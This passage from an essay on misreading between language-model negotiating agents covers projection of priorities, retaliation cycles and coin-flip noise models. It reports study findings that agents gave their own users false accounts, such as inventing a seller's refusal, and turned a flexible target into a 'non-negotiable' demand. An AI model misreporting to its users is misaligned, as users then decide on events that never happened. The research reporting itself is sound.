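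The failure is still odd, because either agent could have avoided it without understanding its partner, by insisting on its own favourite outcome for that issue. A deal can only miss that outcome if one agent proposes something worse for both sides and the other accepts it. Perhaps the proposer thought it was making a concession, which would fit an agent that expects its partner to want the opposite of what it wants. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues did not trace individual proposals.

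### The same transcript with a different stake

After the negotiations, Li and colleagues froze the transcripts and used them for 2,880 tests. In most of these, a model read a complete transcript and reported one side's top priority, issue ranking and lowest acceptable value. The researchers then changed one circumstance at a time without changing the evidence about what that side wanted.

The most important test varied the reader's own table of points. If an agent that had taken part were given a new table, its earlier offers would no longer make sense, so the test used an outside reader, which received the transcript and a table of its own. In one condition, the reader had the same priorities as the partner whose wishes it had to infer, and in the other it had opposed priorities.

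| Condition | Top priority correct |
|---|---|
| Reader in the seat of a negotiator | 51.2% |
| Outside reader | 53.8% |
| Outside reader with the partner's own priorities | 66.6% |
| Outside reader with opposed priorities | 51.6% |
| Partner's messages rewritten in an assertive tone | 52.5% |
| Partner's messages rewritten in an accommodating tone | 47.2% |
| Partner described as senior | 52.8% |
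| Partner described as junior | 52.8% |

With five issues, guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy, so the readers did use some information from the transcripts. But accuracy shifted by 15.0 points (95 per cent interval 10.9 to 19.1) when only the reader's own table changed. A reader that relied only on the partner's words and offers, which were the same in both conditions, would have given the same answer each time.

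Psychologists call this projection, meaning that the reader fills gaps in the evidence with its own preferences. The direction of the change supports this explanation, because a reader that assumes its partner wants what it wants will be right more often when the two do want the same thing, even if it understands the partner no better. Suppose the reader copied its own top priority in some share of cases and otherwise used the transcript equally well in both conditions. Copying would always give the right answer with the partner's table and never with an opposed one, so the gap of 15 points would mean that the reader copied in 15 per cent of cases. This estimate is rough, since a model may combine its own priorities with the transcript in every answer.

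Tone mattered less. Accuracy was 5.3 points higher when the partner's messages were rewritten in an assertive style than in an accommodating one, with the same offers, perhaps because a firmly worded demand is a clearer sign of what someone cares about. Calling the partner senior or junior did not change how accurately the reader identified its top priority, but it did affect how tough the reader thought the partner was. The reader estimated a senior partner's minimum acceptable value about 1.1 points higher on a 100-point scale, although the label gave no information about that value.

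The readers' stated confidence was only slightly higher when they were right than when they were wrong. It averaged 0.537 when they had identified the top priority correctly and 0.520 when they had not. An agent that asked for clarification only when its confidence was low would therefore ask almost as often after reading a message correctly as after misreading it.

Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent could tell what its partner believed about it. The agent's answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 per cent of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that agents track the conversation better than the preferences behind it. But a single model answered all 2,880 tests, so much of the agreement may arise because the same model draws similar conclusions each time it reads the same transcript.

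The other results are also limited because only one model read the transcripts. Projection appeared regardless of which model family had written the transcript or which seat it had occupied, with a gap of between 13.8 and 17.5 points, so the effect probably doesn't come from one peculiar set of conversations. It could still be a tendency of the model that read them.

### Wrong about the partner or wrong about the sentence

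A reader can get a negotiator's priorities wrong without misreading a message, so these results do not amount to a misreading rate of nearly 50 per cent. A negotiator may never say what matters most to it, and then the reader has to guess from its offers. Where the rules allowed agents to misrepresent their priorities, a reader could also understand a lie correctly and go wrong by believing it.

Li and colleagues did not test what agents meant by individual sentences, so their study contains no rate of misreading in the sense used here. It is still relevant because, in Abbaschian's account, a receiver combines a message's wording with its own expectations. An agent that expects its partner to share its priorities will have the wrong expectations whenever their priorities differ. Suppose a supplier that cares mainly about dates writes "We need some flexibility on your side" to a buyer that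 cares mainly about price. The buyer may take this as a request for more money when the supplier meant a later delivery. The link between misjudged priorities and misread sentences is an inference, but an experimenter could test it with the study's method by keeping an ambiguous sentence fixed and changing only the reader's table.

Projection could also do harm even when agents read every sentence correctly. A buyer that thinks its supplier cares mainly about price will offer more money, and the supplier will turn it down. The buyer may then conclude that the supplier is being unreasonable, when the buyer offered the wrong thing.

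### Claims that contradict the agents' own exchange

Another kind of error is easier to check because the messages contain the right answer. If an offer rises from $10,800 to $11,000 and an agent tells its partner "you raised your offer by $1,000", the claim is wrong whatever the partner meant. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, counted such claims in October 2026 in 11,200 runs across seven bargaining games and eight models. They compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a user, played by another language model, during the negotiation.

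The share of agents that made at least one inaccurate claim to the other side about the state of the negotiation was 1.7 per cent without a user and 3.6 per cent with one. It rose from 3.1 to 9.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 4.4 to 7.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, but fell from 1.2 to 0.1 for GPT-5.6 Terra. These are shares of agents in whole games, so the rate per message must be lower. Negotiations with a user also lasted longer, which gave agents more chances to make inaccurate claims. When Pan and colleagues adjusted for length across all the kinds of misconduct towards the other side that they recorded, about a third of the increase disappeared.

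Agents gave false accounts to their own users more often. In 13 per cent of games with a user, the agent's report contradicted its exchange with the other side or left out an important alternative. This share ranged from 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent urged its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not go any lower, although the seller had never said so. Such false reports matter for cooperation because the user then decides how to treat the seller based on a refusal that never happened.

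Pan and colleagues use "misunderstanding" for any inaccurate statement about the negotiation that an agent makes to the other side, whatever the cause. The agent might have misread an offer, lost track of the numbers or tried to bluff. The researchers found practically no connection between such statements and an agent's payoff, and regard them as a failure rather than a tactic. Successful bluffing is therefore unlikely to be the general explanation, but some of the statements could still be bluffs that gained nothing. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the false claims, so the counts also depend on how well it read the transcripts.

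In one example from the study, a user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Agents presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17.4 per cent of runs with a user, compared with 2.9 per cent of runs without one. They may have understood the wish and exaggerated it deliberately, although exaggeration was only weakly linked to better payoffs. Either way, the partner receives an ultimatum the user never intended. If the partner then reacts angrily, it has read the agent's message correctly, and the distortion happened before the agent sent it.

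### Whether models tend towards hostile readings

The direction of an error matters at least as much for cooperation as its frequency. An agent that mistakes an offer for a threat may start a quarrel, whereas the reverse mistake may cause the agent a loss but doesn't start a quarrel.

Psychologists study this tendency by giving people short stories about ambiguous acts, such as a classmate spilling a drink over somebody, and asking whether the act was deliberate. A comparable test for agents would need offers and threats whose intention is known but whose wording permits both readings. If a model mistook 30 per cent of the offers for threats and 10 per cent of the threats for offers, it would be biased towards hostile readings. If both rates were 20 per cent, and there were equal numbers of offers and threats, it would misread just as often overall but have no bias in either direction. Counting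 hostile readings alone would not be enough, because a model that classifies every message as a threat is right about all the real threats.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran a test like this. The wrong options in Yang and colleagues' questions were about categories and attributes, so choosing one could not show that a model had read hostility into a message. Li and colleagues' comparison of tones comes closer. If the reader had taken an assertive style as a sign of aggression, it might have estimated a higher minimum acceptable value for the partner. The estimate rose by only 0.4 points, which is small enough to be chance. This is evidence against a strong reaction to firm wording, but the messages were ordinary negotiation messages in a firmer style, and the reader did not have to judge whether they contained a threat.

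There is also some evidence on how models explain what people do. In *Talent or Luck?* (2025), Raj, Banerjee and colleagues gave three models short descriptions of people who succeeded or failed, for instance in a programming class. The model had to attribute each outcome to effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. From the probabilities that the model assigned to these four causes, the researchers calculated

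$$d = (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{ability}}) - (p_{\text{difficulty}} + p_{\text{luck}})$$

The value is positive when the model attributed the cause to the person and negative when it attributed it to the circumstances. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest of the three models, leaned towards circumstances, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B leaned towards the person. The explanations also varied with the gender, race, religion and nationality that a person's name and description suggested.

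A habit of blaming the person could make an agent less forgiving when a partner fails to deliver, but blaming someone is far from assuming they are hostile. A model that attributes a failed exam to low effort has judged the student's diligence without accusing the student of wanting to do harm. The people in these descriptions had done nothing to the model or to anyone it represented, and the models are much older than those that Pan and colleagues used. Raj and colleagues designed their test to find social bias, and it is well suited to that. To learn whether an agent would attribute a late delivery to bad weather or bad faith, an experimenter would have to make the agent the buyer waiting for the goods.

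## How one misreading turns into retaliation

Suppose agents A and B maintain a customer database. Every night, each is supposed to clean its own half, which takes computing time, and then send the other a one-sentence report. Neither can open the other's half, and the benefits of cleaning only show at the end of the month. Cleaning counts as cooperation and skipping as defection, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both agents play tit-for-tat and report honestly.

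On the second night, A cleans its half and writes "All done, the duplicates are yours". A means that the duplicate records it found belong to B's half. B thinks A has left its own duplicates for B to clear up, and records a defection.

| Night | A's move | What B thinks A did | B's move | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | C | D | C | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | C | C | D | 0 | 5 |
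| 4 | D | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | C | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | D | D | C | 5 | 0 |

B skips the third night, as tit-for-tat requires after a defection. A has read every report correctly, and as far as it can tell, B skipped for no reason, so A skips the fourth night. By then B has read A's report about the third night and gone back to work. Each punishment comes just after the other agent has returned to cooperating, so it provokes another. This continues even though B misread only one sentence and every later entry in its record is correct. From the third night on, each agent gets 5 points every two nights, an average of 2.5 a night instead of 3.

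A did nothing wrong but loses first. After three nights, A has three fewer points than it would have had without the misreading, and B has two more. If B could see its points every night, it would not retaliate, because a cooperator gets 3 points only when its partner also cooperates. Misread reports are dangerous when the benefits arrive late or depend partly on luck, because the agent can't then use them to tell what its partner did.

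### A second misreading, and the long run

On the sixth night A skips and B works. If both read the reports correctly, they swap roles again on the seventh. But if a second error makes A think B skipped as well, both skip the seventh night and go on skipping at 1 point a night, because each now sees a real defection every time. If instead B mistakes A's admission for a report of finished work, both clean on the seventh night and cooperation resumes. Agents stuck in mutual defection can also recover by luck. If one of them misreads a skip as work, the alternation returns, and another such error can restore cooperation.

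To find the long-run average, it helps to follow the copying. A's first move determines B's second move, which determines A's third, and so on. B's first move starts another chain of the same kind. Every night, one agent's move belongs to the first chain and the other agent's move to the second, and a misreading flips the move in one chain without touching the other. Suppose each agent misreads each report with probability ε, independently and equally often in both directions. The probability that a chain stands at cooperation in round n is then

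$$p_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (1-2\varepsilon)^{n-1}\right]$$

and each agent's expected points in that round are

$$3p_n^2 + 5p_n(1-p_n) + 0\cdot(1-p_n)p_n + (1-p_n)^2$$

The four terms stand for mutual cooperation, defecting against a cooperator, cooperating with a defector and mutual defection. As the game goes on, the effect of the peaceful start fades and p approaches one half. Each outcome then has a probability of one quarter, and the average is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points, as in Boerlijst and colleagues' formula.

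Rarer errors only delay the decline. These are the average points per round, counted from the start of the game:

| Length of game | Each agent misreads 1% of reports | Each agent misreads 5% of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 2.95 | 2.79 |
| 100 rounds | 2.62 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 rounds | 2.29 | 2.26 |

Rare misreadings lower the average payoff only slightly in a ten-round game, the length that many experiments with language models use, because most games contain no misreadings. If agents only mistook cooperation for defection, and never the reverse, both chains would end in defection and the long-run average payoff would be 1.

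### Neither side thinks it owes an apology

Contrite tit-for-tat would not end this cycle of retaliation. Wu and Axelrod recommend contrition for slips, which the player at fault knows about. In the database example, B should accept A's punishment, but B's record wrongly shows that A shirked first, and A doesn't know that B misread the report.

Boerlijst and colleagues write out the players' standing twice, once as the mistaken player sees it and once as it really is. The two versions never converge, because each new defection confirms what both players already believed.

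Boyd and Mathew (2021) point out that such differences in belief often make cooperation collapse. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a study of conflicts in which each side has its own version of history, adds that compromise can then look like giving in to a bully, and that neither side apologises because each is waiting for the other to do so. It also criticises formal theories of cooperation for assuming, usually implicitly, that both players know the same history.

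Other strategies that rely on standing can do even worse. Boerlijst and colleagues examined one called Remorse, which cooperates only if it was in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the previous round. After a single misperception, two such players average 1.75 points with the usual payoffs.

A strategy called Pavlov recovers from a misreading because its response doesn't depend on who is to blame. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. If B had misread A on the second night and both had played Pavlov, B would have defected alone on the third night, both would have defected on the fourth, and both would have cooperated again from the fifth. A would still have lost points because of B's error, scoring 1 instead of 6 over the third and fourth nights, while B would have lost nothing.

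Pavlov has other weaknesses. It cooperates every second round with a partner that always defects. Boerlijst and colleagues also show that a population of Pavlov players can resist invaders only if T + wP is less than R + wR, where w is the probability of another round. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, w would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Boyd and Mathew note that Pavlov and generous tit-for-tat can both cope with rare perception errors, but that nobody had shown that either sustains cooperation when such errors are frequent.

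### When the record shows every move

If the program reports every move exactly, a misread message can change only B's expectations or its judgement of A's motives, and retaliation needs a further step.

One possibility is a pre-emptive defection. Suppose A writes "I can't carry you forever", as a joke after a good round, and B fears that A has given up on cooperation. If B is right, cooperating once more costs it 1 point, because it gets 0 instead of 1. If B is wrong and A plays tit-for-tat, defecting gains B 2 points now. It costs B 3 points in the next round, when A strikes back and B accepts the punishment. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, the expected loss is 0.9 × 3 − 2, or 0.7 points. B therefore does better to defect if its probability p that A has given up satisfies

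$$p \times 1 > (1-p) \times 0.7$$

which means p greater than about 41 per cent. A misread joke that raised B's fear from 20 to 50 per cent would be enough. The calculation assumes that B returns to cooperation as soon as it sees that A cooperated, and that A's only alternative to tit-for-tat is to defect forever. Whether a language model weighs its choices in anything like this way is another matter.

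An exact record also gives B a chance to notice its mistake. After B's pre-emptive defection, the next prompt shows that A cooperated and B did not. A contrite player that judges standing by moves alone would see that it was in the wrong and accept one round of punishment. Contrition can therefore work when an agent misreads a message about future moves, even though it fails when an agent misreads a report of a move. It would also fail here if B counted A's supposed threat as a provocation, because B would then consider its defection justified despite the record.

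B may instead believe that A has broken a promise. Suppose A writes "I'll cooperate unless I run short", and B remembers only "I'll cooperate". When A runs short in the sixth round, it defects. Both agents know this, but only B thinks A broke a promise. Tit-for-tat would answer with one defection whatever A had promised, but an agent that treats a broken promise as worse than an ordinary defection might refuse to cooperate for the rest of the game because of the misreading.

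### How language models answer a defection

How much a misreading disrupts cooperation depends on what the agents do after they believe a partner has defected. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with this partner again. The result held when the researchers changed the order of the options, the labels of the options, and the unit of the payoffs (points, dollars or coins).

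GPT-4 may have defected for reasons other than a grudge. The players knew how many rounds there would be, so defecting throughout was the equilibrium, and it also earned the most points against a partner that would cooperate regardless. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and then always cooperate, it still defected in all ten rounds, so it evidently didn't need to mistrust a partner to exploit it. GPT-4 also had to answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, so it could not reason in writing first.

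In another version, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player could sometimes make mistakes. The warning shortened GPT-4's retaliation but did not prevent it: GPT-4 defected in the second round and went back to cooperating in the third. This is much more lenient than never cooperating again, but tit-for-tat would have made the same moves, because the partner cooperated in the second round. The partner was scripted and ignored the retaliation. If it had played tit-for-tat, GPT-4's one defection would have provoked another, and the alternation in the database example could have followed.

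In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three other models play longer games of 100 rounds against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and repeated each game 100 times. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 mostly cooperated when the partner defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with a partner that never defected, but cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds if the partner ever defected. Its play most resembled grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. If two agents played grim trigger, a single misread report would end their cooperation permanently, and each would then score 1 point a round.

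A random partner is a poor test of forgiveness, though. Nothing the model does can make the partner cooperate more, so defecting in every round earns the most. Llama 3 may have been retaliating, or it may have defected because cooperation would bring no reward.

Llama 2's apparent leniency is also doubtful. When Fontana and colleagues matched it with a partner that always defected and gave it the full record of play, it began to defect after five to ten rounds but gradually returned to cooperating, and from about the fiftieth round it always cooperated. When its prompt included only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Its return to cooperation therefore seems to reflect a failure to use a long record more than forgiveness. Because of this, the researchers used the ten-round window in their main experiments.

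They also checked whether the models understood their prompts by asking, for example, which move a player had made in a given round. The models answered most kinds of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time. An exact record therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent knows what happened, at least with models of that generation.

These models are now several generations old, and later work only partly fills the gap. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. Games lasted 50 rounds or ended with a 5 per cent chance after each round. The researchers describe the models as nice, provocable and generous: they start by cooperating, punish defection and sometimes forgive it. If that is right, newer models could get out of a cycle of retaliation more easily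 than GPT-4 did.

The evidence for this description is weak. The main text gives no figure for how often a model forgave a defection, and Singh and colleagues contradict themselves on a related point, saying in one place that models adapt to a change in the partner's strategy at least as well as people, and in another that they adapt worse. In their table, models adapted faster, taking 3.7 rounds compared with 5.4 for people, but only ten people took part.

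In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) studied ten-round games between language-model agents, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all from 2024. The agents defected more often as the end approached. The language of the prompt, English or Vietnamese, sometimes affected their play as much as the choice of model, so a rate of retaliation measured in English may not hold in other languages. To identify strategies, Huynh and colleagues trained a classifier on the moves of standard strategies such as tit-for-tat and applied it to sequences of the agents' moves. The classifier can show which strategy an agent's play resembles, but it doesn't test how the agent responds to one unexpected defection from a partner that has otherwise cooperated.

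The players in all four experiments exchanged moves but no messages, and when GPT-4 punished its partner, the partner really had defected. The studies therefore cannot show a misread message leading to retaliation. At most, they show how a model might behave once it believed its partner had defected.

### People who had to infer their partner's move

An experiment with people covers more of the sequence, because the researchers recorded what each player did, what the partner thought the player had done, and how the partner responded. In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) had 80 people play games of repeated rounds, with a 90 per cent chance of another round after each one. Players saw only their own payoffs. For 44 of them, the payoffs were exact and so revealed the partner's move. For the other 36, the computer added a random amount between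 −24 and 24 to each payoff.

Before this adjustment, a player who cooperated earned 48 points if the partner also cooperated and 13 if the partner defected. After it, the player could end up with anything from 24 to 72 points in the first case and from −11 to 37 in the second. A cooperator who received 50 points could be certain that the partner had cooperated, but one who received 30 could not tell from the payoff alone. Players also received a rough signal of whether the partner's payoff was above or below a value they had chosen. After each round, they estimated how likely it was that the partner had cooperated and earned extra points for accuracy.

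Players in the noisy games were wrong about their partner's move 17 per cent of the time in the first three games and 15 per cent in the last three. When their payoff fell in the ambiguous range, they were wrong about a third of the time. Outside that range, they were still wrong about 8 per cent of the time, even though the payoff was enough to identify the move.

The table compares the two groups, with all figures in per cent. The last three rows come from recalculating the researchers' data.

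| | Exact payoffs | Noisy payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the very first round | 57 | 61 |
| Cooperation in games 1 to 3 | 66 | 45 |
| Cooperation in games 8 to 10 | 68 | 37 |
| Cooperation in all games | 68 | 40 |
| Rounds in which the player thought the partner had defected | 32 | 55 |
| Defections after a perceived defection | 86 | 85 |
| Defections after perceived cooperation | 9 | 36 |

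The recalculation is necessary because Evans and Sesmero treat shares of all rounds as rates of response. They report, for example, that players in noisy games answered a perceived defection with defection 47 per cent of the time. But their four figures for each group add up to 100 per cent, so 47 per cent must be the share of all rounds in which a player both perceived a defection and defected. Players perceived a defection in 55 per cent of rounds, and dividing 47 by 55 gives a response rate of 85 per cent.

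After the correction, the experiment shows that players in noisy games retaliated against perceived defections almost exactly as often as players with exact information, though they had much more reason to doubt what they had seen. This contradicts Evans and Sesmero's suggestion that players in noisy games more often gave their partner the benefit of the doubt. These players also perceived defections more often, partly by mistake and partly because their partners really did defect more.

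The larger change, in the last row, is that players in noisy games were four times as likely to defect after a round in which they believed their partner had cooperated. Evans and Sesmero suggest that players may have defected pre-emptively because they feared they had missed a defection, or may have hoped that their own defection would go unnoticed. The figures don't show which motive players had. They also include players who always defected, which was the most common strategy in the noisy games. The researchers estimate that by the last three games, tit-for-tat accounted for 54 per cent of play with exact payoffs but only 15 per cent with noisy ones.

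Some of the damage therefore came from the players knowing that misperceptions were possible, and not only from punishing partners who had done nothing wrong. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 became more cooperative after they told it that partners make mistakes, but their warning was about a different kind of error. GPT-4 could see its partner's move and only had reason to doubt that the partner intended it, which is a reason to be lenient. The human players couldn't be sure what the move was, which also gave them a chance to cheat undetected. Language-model agents that know their reports may be misread are in the same position as the human players, so warning them about misreading might make them less cooperative.

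The human result is also uncertain. Evans and Sesmero ran only seven sessions, three with noise and four without, and players within a session influenced one another. With so few independent groups, the reported significance levels are unreliable. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette in which imperfect private signals about the partner's move did not significantly reduce cooperation. Players in that study knew exactly how accurate their signals were, whereas Evans and Sesmero's players had to work out what a payoff implied. This may explain the difference, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

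An experimenter could use the same method with language models by having two agents learn of each other's moves only through written reports. After each report, a separate copy of the receiving agent would state what it thought the sender had done, so that the question could not influence the game. The program would record the true move, so the experimenter could identify each misreading and then check whether the receiver retaliated in later rounds and how the sender responded. The experimenter would also need to replay the game from the misread round with an unambiguous report in place of the misread one, because language-model agents also defect for reasons unrelated to what they read.

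## Why coin-flip noise describes misreading poorly

Researchers who simulate repeated games usually leave messages out and flip some of the players' moves at random. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, did this with strategies that language models devised. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and had ChatGPT-4o turn the descriptions into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. In the noisy matches, each player's move had an independent 10 per cent chance of being flipped, so these matches averaged 200 flipped moves.

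With the researchers' basic prompt, two of ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 points a round without noise and 2.62 with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.99 to 2.07. At this error rate, two players who always try to cooperate would average 2.89 points, two who play generous tit-for-tat 2.74, and two who play plain tit-for-tat 2.25, so Claude's cooperative strategies did worse than plain tit-for-tat. They earned 2.51 when the researchers had Claude first plan for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapt the plan to the game.

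Noise also helped aggressive strategies take over. Willis and colleagues simulated populations of twelve players in which the more successful attitudes multiplied until only one was left. With Claude's basic strategies and equal numbers of each attitude at the start, aggression took over in 4 of 100 simulations without noise and 15 with it. When Claude had first criticised and revised its strategies, the figures were 16 and 37. The researchers suggest that noise hides exploitation, because the victim can't tell whether a defection was deliberate.

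Willis and colleagues meant the flips to represent mistakes in carrying out a move, which suited their study because their players exchanged no messages. Coin flips are less suitable for predicting the effects of misread messages. A flip is equally likely in every round, in both directions and for every pair of players. It has only two outcomes, and neither the history of the game nor the stakes affect it. These assumptions are all doubtful for misreading, but some matter much more than others.

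### Errors that run in one direction

No experiment has established whether language models mistake offers for threats more often than the reverse, so there is no evidence for or against the assumption that the two errors are equally likely. Researchers can still calculate how much conclusions about cooperation depend on that assumption.

Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat and learn of each other's moves only from reports. Each misreads 4 per cent of reports of cooperation as defection, and never misreads defection as cooperation. The 4 per cent figure is only illustrative, though it is close to the overall rate that Yang and colleagues found for factual questions.

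Cooperation lasts until one of the agents misreads a report. The chance of this is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent a round, so it takes 12.8 rounds on average. The agents then usually take turns defecting. While they do, only one of the two reports in each round describes cooperation, so the chance of another misreading is 4 per cent, and it takes another 25 rounds on average. Occasionally both agents misread in the same round and skip the alternation, which shortens the total slightly. The expected number of rounds before both defect for good is

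$$\frac{2}{0.04} - \frac{1}{1-0.96^2} \approx 50 - 12.8 \approx 37$$

After that, each agent gets 1 point a round for the rest of the game, whereas the long-run average with symmetric errors is 2.25. The table shows the average points per round from the start of the game.

| Length of game | 4% errors in both directions | 4% errors, only cooperation misread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 2.82 | 2.80 |
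| 100 rounds | 2.36 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 rounds | 2.26 | 1.06 |

In a ten-round game, an experimenter could hardly tell the two kinds of error apart by looking at payoffs, but in a long game, the coin-flip model would predict more than twice the actual payoff.

A forgiving strategy removes most of this difference. Suppose both agents play generous tit-for-tat and forgive one perceived defection in three. If one agent cooperates, the other cooperates next with probability 0.96 + 0.04/3, or 0.973. If one defects, the other cooperates next with probability 1/3. In the long run, the probability p that an agent cooperates must satisfy

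$$p = 0.973\,p + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p)$$

which gives p ≈ 0.926. The two agents' moves in the same round are independent of each other, so the average payoff is 1 + 3p − p², or about 2.92 points. Symmetric errors of 4 per cent give 2.93. So if each misreading is an isolated accident, forgiving agents do almost equally well whichever way the errors run.

### Errors that the same reader keeps making

Some messages are probably easier to misread than others. If misreadings were coin flips, every message would carry the same risk for a given receiver, and nobody could predict which ones it would misread. But the network that Yang and colleagues trained predicted misreadings better than chance, and it ranked the messages by risk almost as well without information about which model would receive them. Messages that are risky for one receiver therefore tend to be risky for the others too.

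The same error can also recur because agents repeat themselves. A supplier's agent may end every report with "all sorted on our side", and the buyer's agent may take this each time to mean that the supplier will do no more work on the order. A faulty summary can also make an error recur.

The repetition will rarely be perfect, because the prompt grows each round, which puts a familiar phrase in a new context, and many agents run with some randomness. None of the experiments described so far tracks whether a language model that misreads a partner in one round does so again in the next. Comparing isolated errors with errors that repeat every round helps show how much this could matter.

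Suppose, then, that 96 per cent of agents read every message correctly, and the other 4 per cent take every cooperative message for a defection. All of them play generous tit-for-tat, forgive one perceived defection in three, and meet partners at random. An agent that always misreads believes that its partner defects in every round. It therefore cooperates only when it forgives, in 1/3 of rounds. Its partner reads correctly, so it always cooperates after one of these rounds and forgives 1/3 of the defections. It cooperates in

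$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{5}{9}$$

of rounds, or 56 per cent.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Cooperation | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read correctly | 92.2% | 100% each | 3.00 each |
| One always misreads | 7.7% | Misreader 33%, partner 56% | Misreader 2.70, partner 1.59 |
| Both always misread | 0.2% | 33% each | 1.89 each |

The average payoff in this population is 2.93 points, almost the same as the 2.92 points with isolated errors. But with isolated errors, every pair quarrels occasionally and cooperates about 93 per cent of the time in the long run. In this population, most pairs never quarrel, while cooperation barely works in about one pair in thirteen. Reporting only the average payoff would hide this difference.

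The agent that has made no mistake loses the most. Its partner's errors reduce its payoff from 3 points to 1.59, while the misreader still gets 2.70. It would do better to defect in every round, because it would then get 5 points in the third of rounds in which the misreader forgives and 1 point in the rest, an average of 2.33. An agent that adjusts its strategy to its payoffs might therefore stop cooperating altogether, and the misreader would then be correct to read it as defecting.

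More forgiveness would help. If both agents forgave half of all perceived defections, the misreader would cooperate in 50 per cent of rounds and its partner in 75 per cent. However, other partners could exploit an agent that forgave more than a third of defections. And when the misreading recurs in every round, forgiveness stops the retaliation only briefly, because the next misreading starts it again.

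An experimenter who counted misread messages would also underestimate this problem. In the example, 4 per cent of agents misread every cooperative message, but only about 2.3 per cent of all cooperative messages are misread, because a misreader's partners send fewer cooperative messages.

Real receivers lie between the two extremes. Those that Yang and colleagues tested had adjusted error rates of 1.5 to 5.5 per cent. If these errors were isolated and one-sided, two generous agents would cooperate 97 per cent of the time at the lowest rate and 90 per cent at the highest. Differences of this size between models are therefore not very harmful in themselves. The greater danger is that a model with a low overall error rate makes all its errors with the same partner.

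### Errors with more than two outcomes

A message can be misread in many ways, whereas a coin flip can only switch a move between cooperation and defection. Suppose one agent writes "I can take your shift on Thursday if you take mine on Friday". The receiver may miss the condition, confuse the days or read the offer as a request for a favour. If it misses the condition, nothing goes wrong until Friday, when it fails to turn up and its partner treats this as defection. In the coin-flip model, an error affects the partner's next move, but here several days of normal cooperation pass between the misreading and the conflict.

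The receiver's action may also be only partly wrong. An agent that should ship forty units and ships thirty has neither fully cooperated nor fully defected. Whether its partner treats the shortfall as a breach depends on the partner's expectations, which may also come from a misread message. A simulation with only two moves has to count each partial shipment as cooperation or defection, and the result may depend on the cutoff.

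### Expectations, history and stakes

The coin-flip model also assumes that agents read messages the same way after a quarrel as before it. But in Abbaschian's account, a receiver's expectations help determine what a message means. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) makes both these expectations and the reading of the words depend on the particular partner. An agent that has just recorded a defection would therefore be more likely to read an ambiguous report from the same partner as evidence of another.

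Such feedback could reduce cooperation, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose each of two generous agents misreads 3 per cent of cooperative reports if it saw cooperation in the previous round, but 30 per cent if it saw defection. Over a long game, the agents misread 6.5 per cent of cooperative reports and cooperate in 88 per cent of rounds. If the rate had stayed at 3 per cent, they would have cooperated in 94 per cent. An experimenter who measured misreading only while the agents were cooperating would therefore overestimate how often they cooperate over the whole game. A constant rate of 6.5 per cent would predict the right level of cooperation, but the experimenter could find that rate only by also observing the agents after defections.

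A reader's own stake may also affect how often it misreads. The outside readers that Li and colleagues tested judged a partner's priorities less accurately when their own priorities were opposed to the partner's than when the two were the same. Coin-flip noise would have produced the same error rate in both conditions. Experimenters would still need to test whether stakes also affect how agents read reports of moves.

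### Models in which the error depends on the message

Theorists have developed several richer models of faulty communication, mostly for situations where an informed sender advises a receiver who then makes a single decision. The models start from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, which measures how much a receiver can learn about a message from the signal that arrives. Abbaschian points out that this theory assumes known, fixed rules for encoding and decoding, whereas people's rules are private and can drift apart.

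A consistent misreading can ruin an agreement even when the channel is perfect. Suppose a sender writes "03/04" for 3 April and the receiver always takes it to mean 4 March. By Shannon's measure, no information is lost, because anyone who knew both conventions could recover the intended date. But the delivery still arrives a month later than the receiver expects.

A simple improvement on the coin flip is to give each signal its own probabilities of error. Hernández and von Stengel (2014), in *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels*, use a list of probabilities p(y|x) that the receiver gets signal y when the sender transmits x. A threat could then be more likely to pass for an offer than an offer for a threat. The receiver chooses the state of the world i with the largest value of

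$$q_i V_i\, p(y \mid x^i)$$

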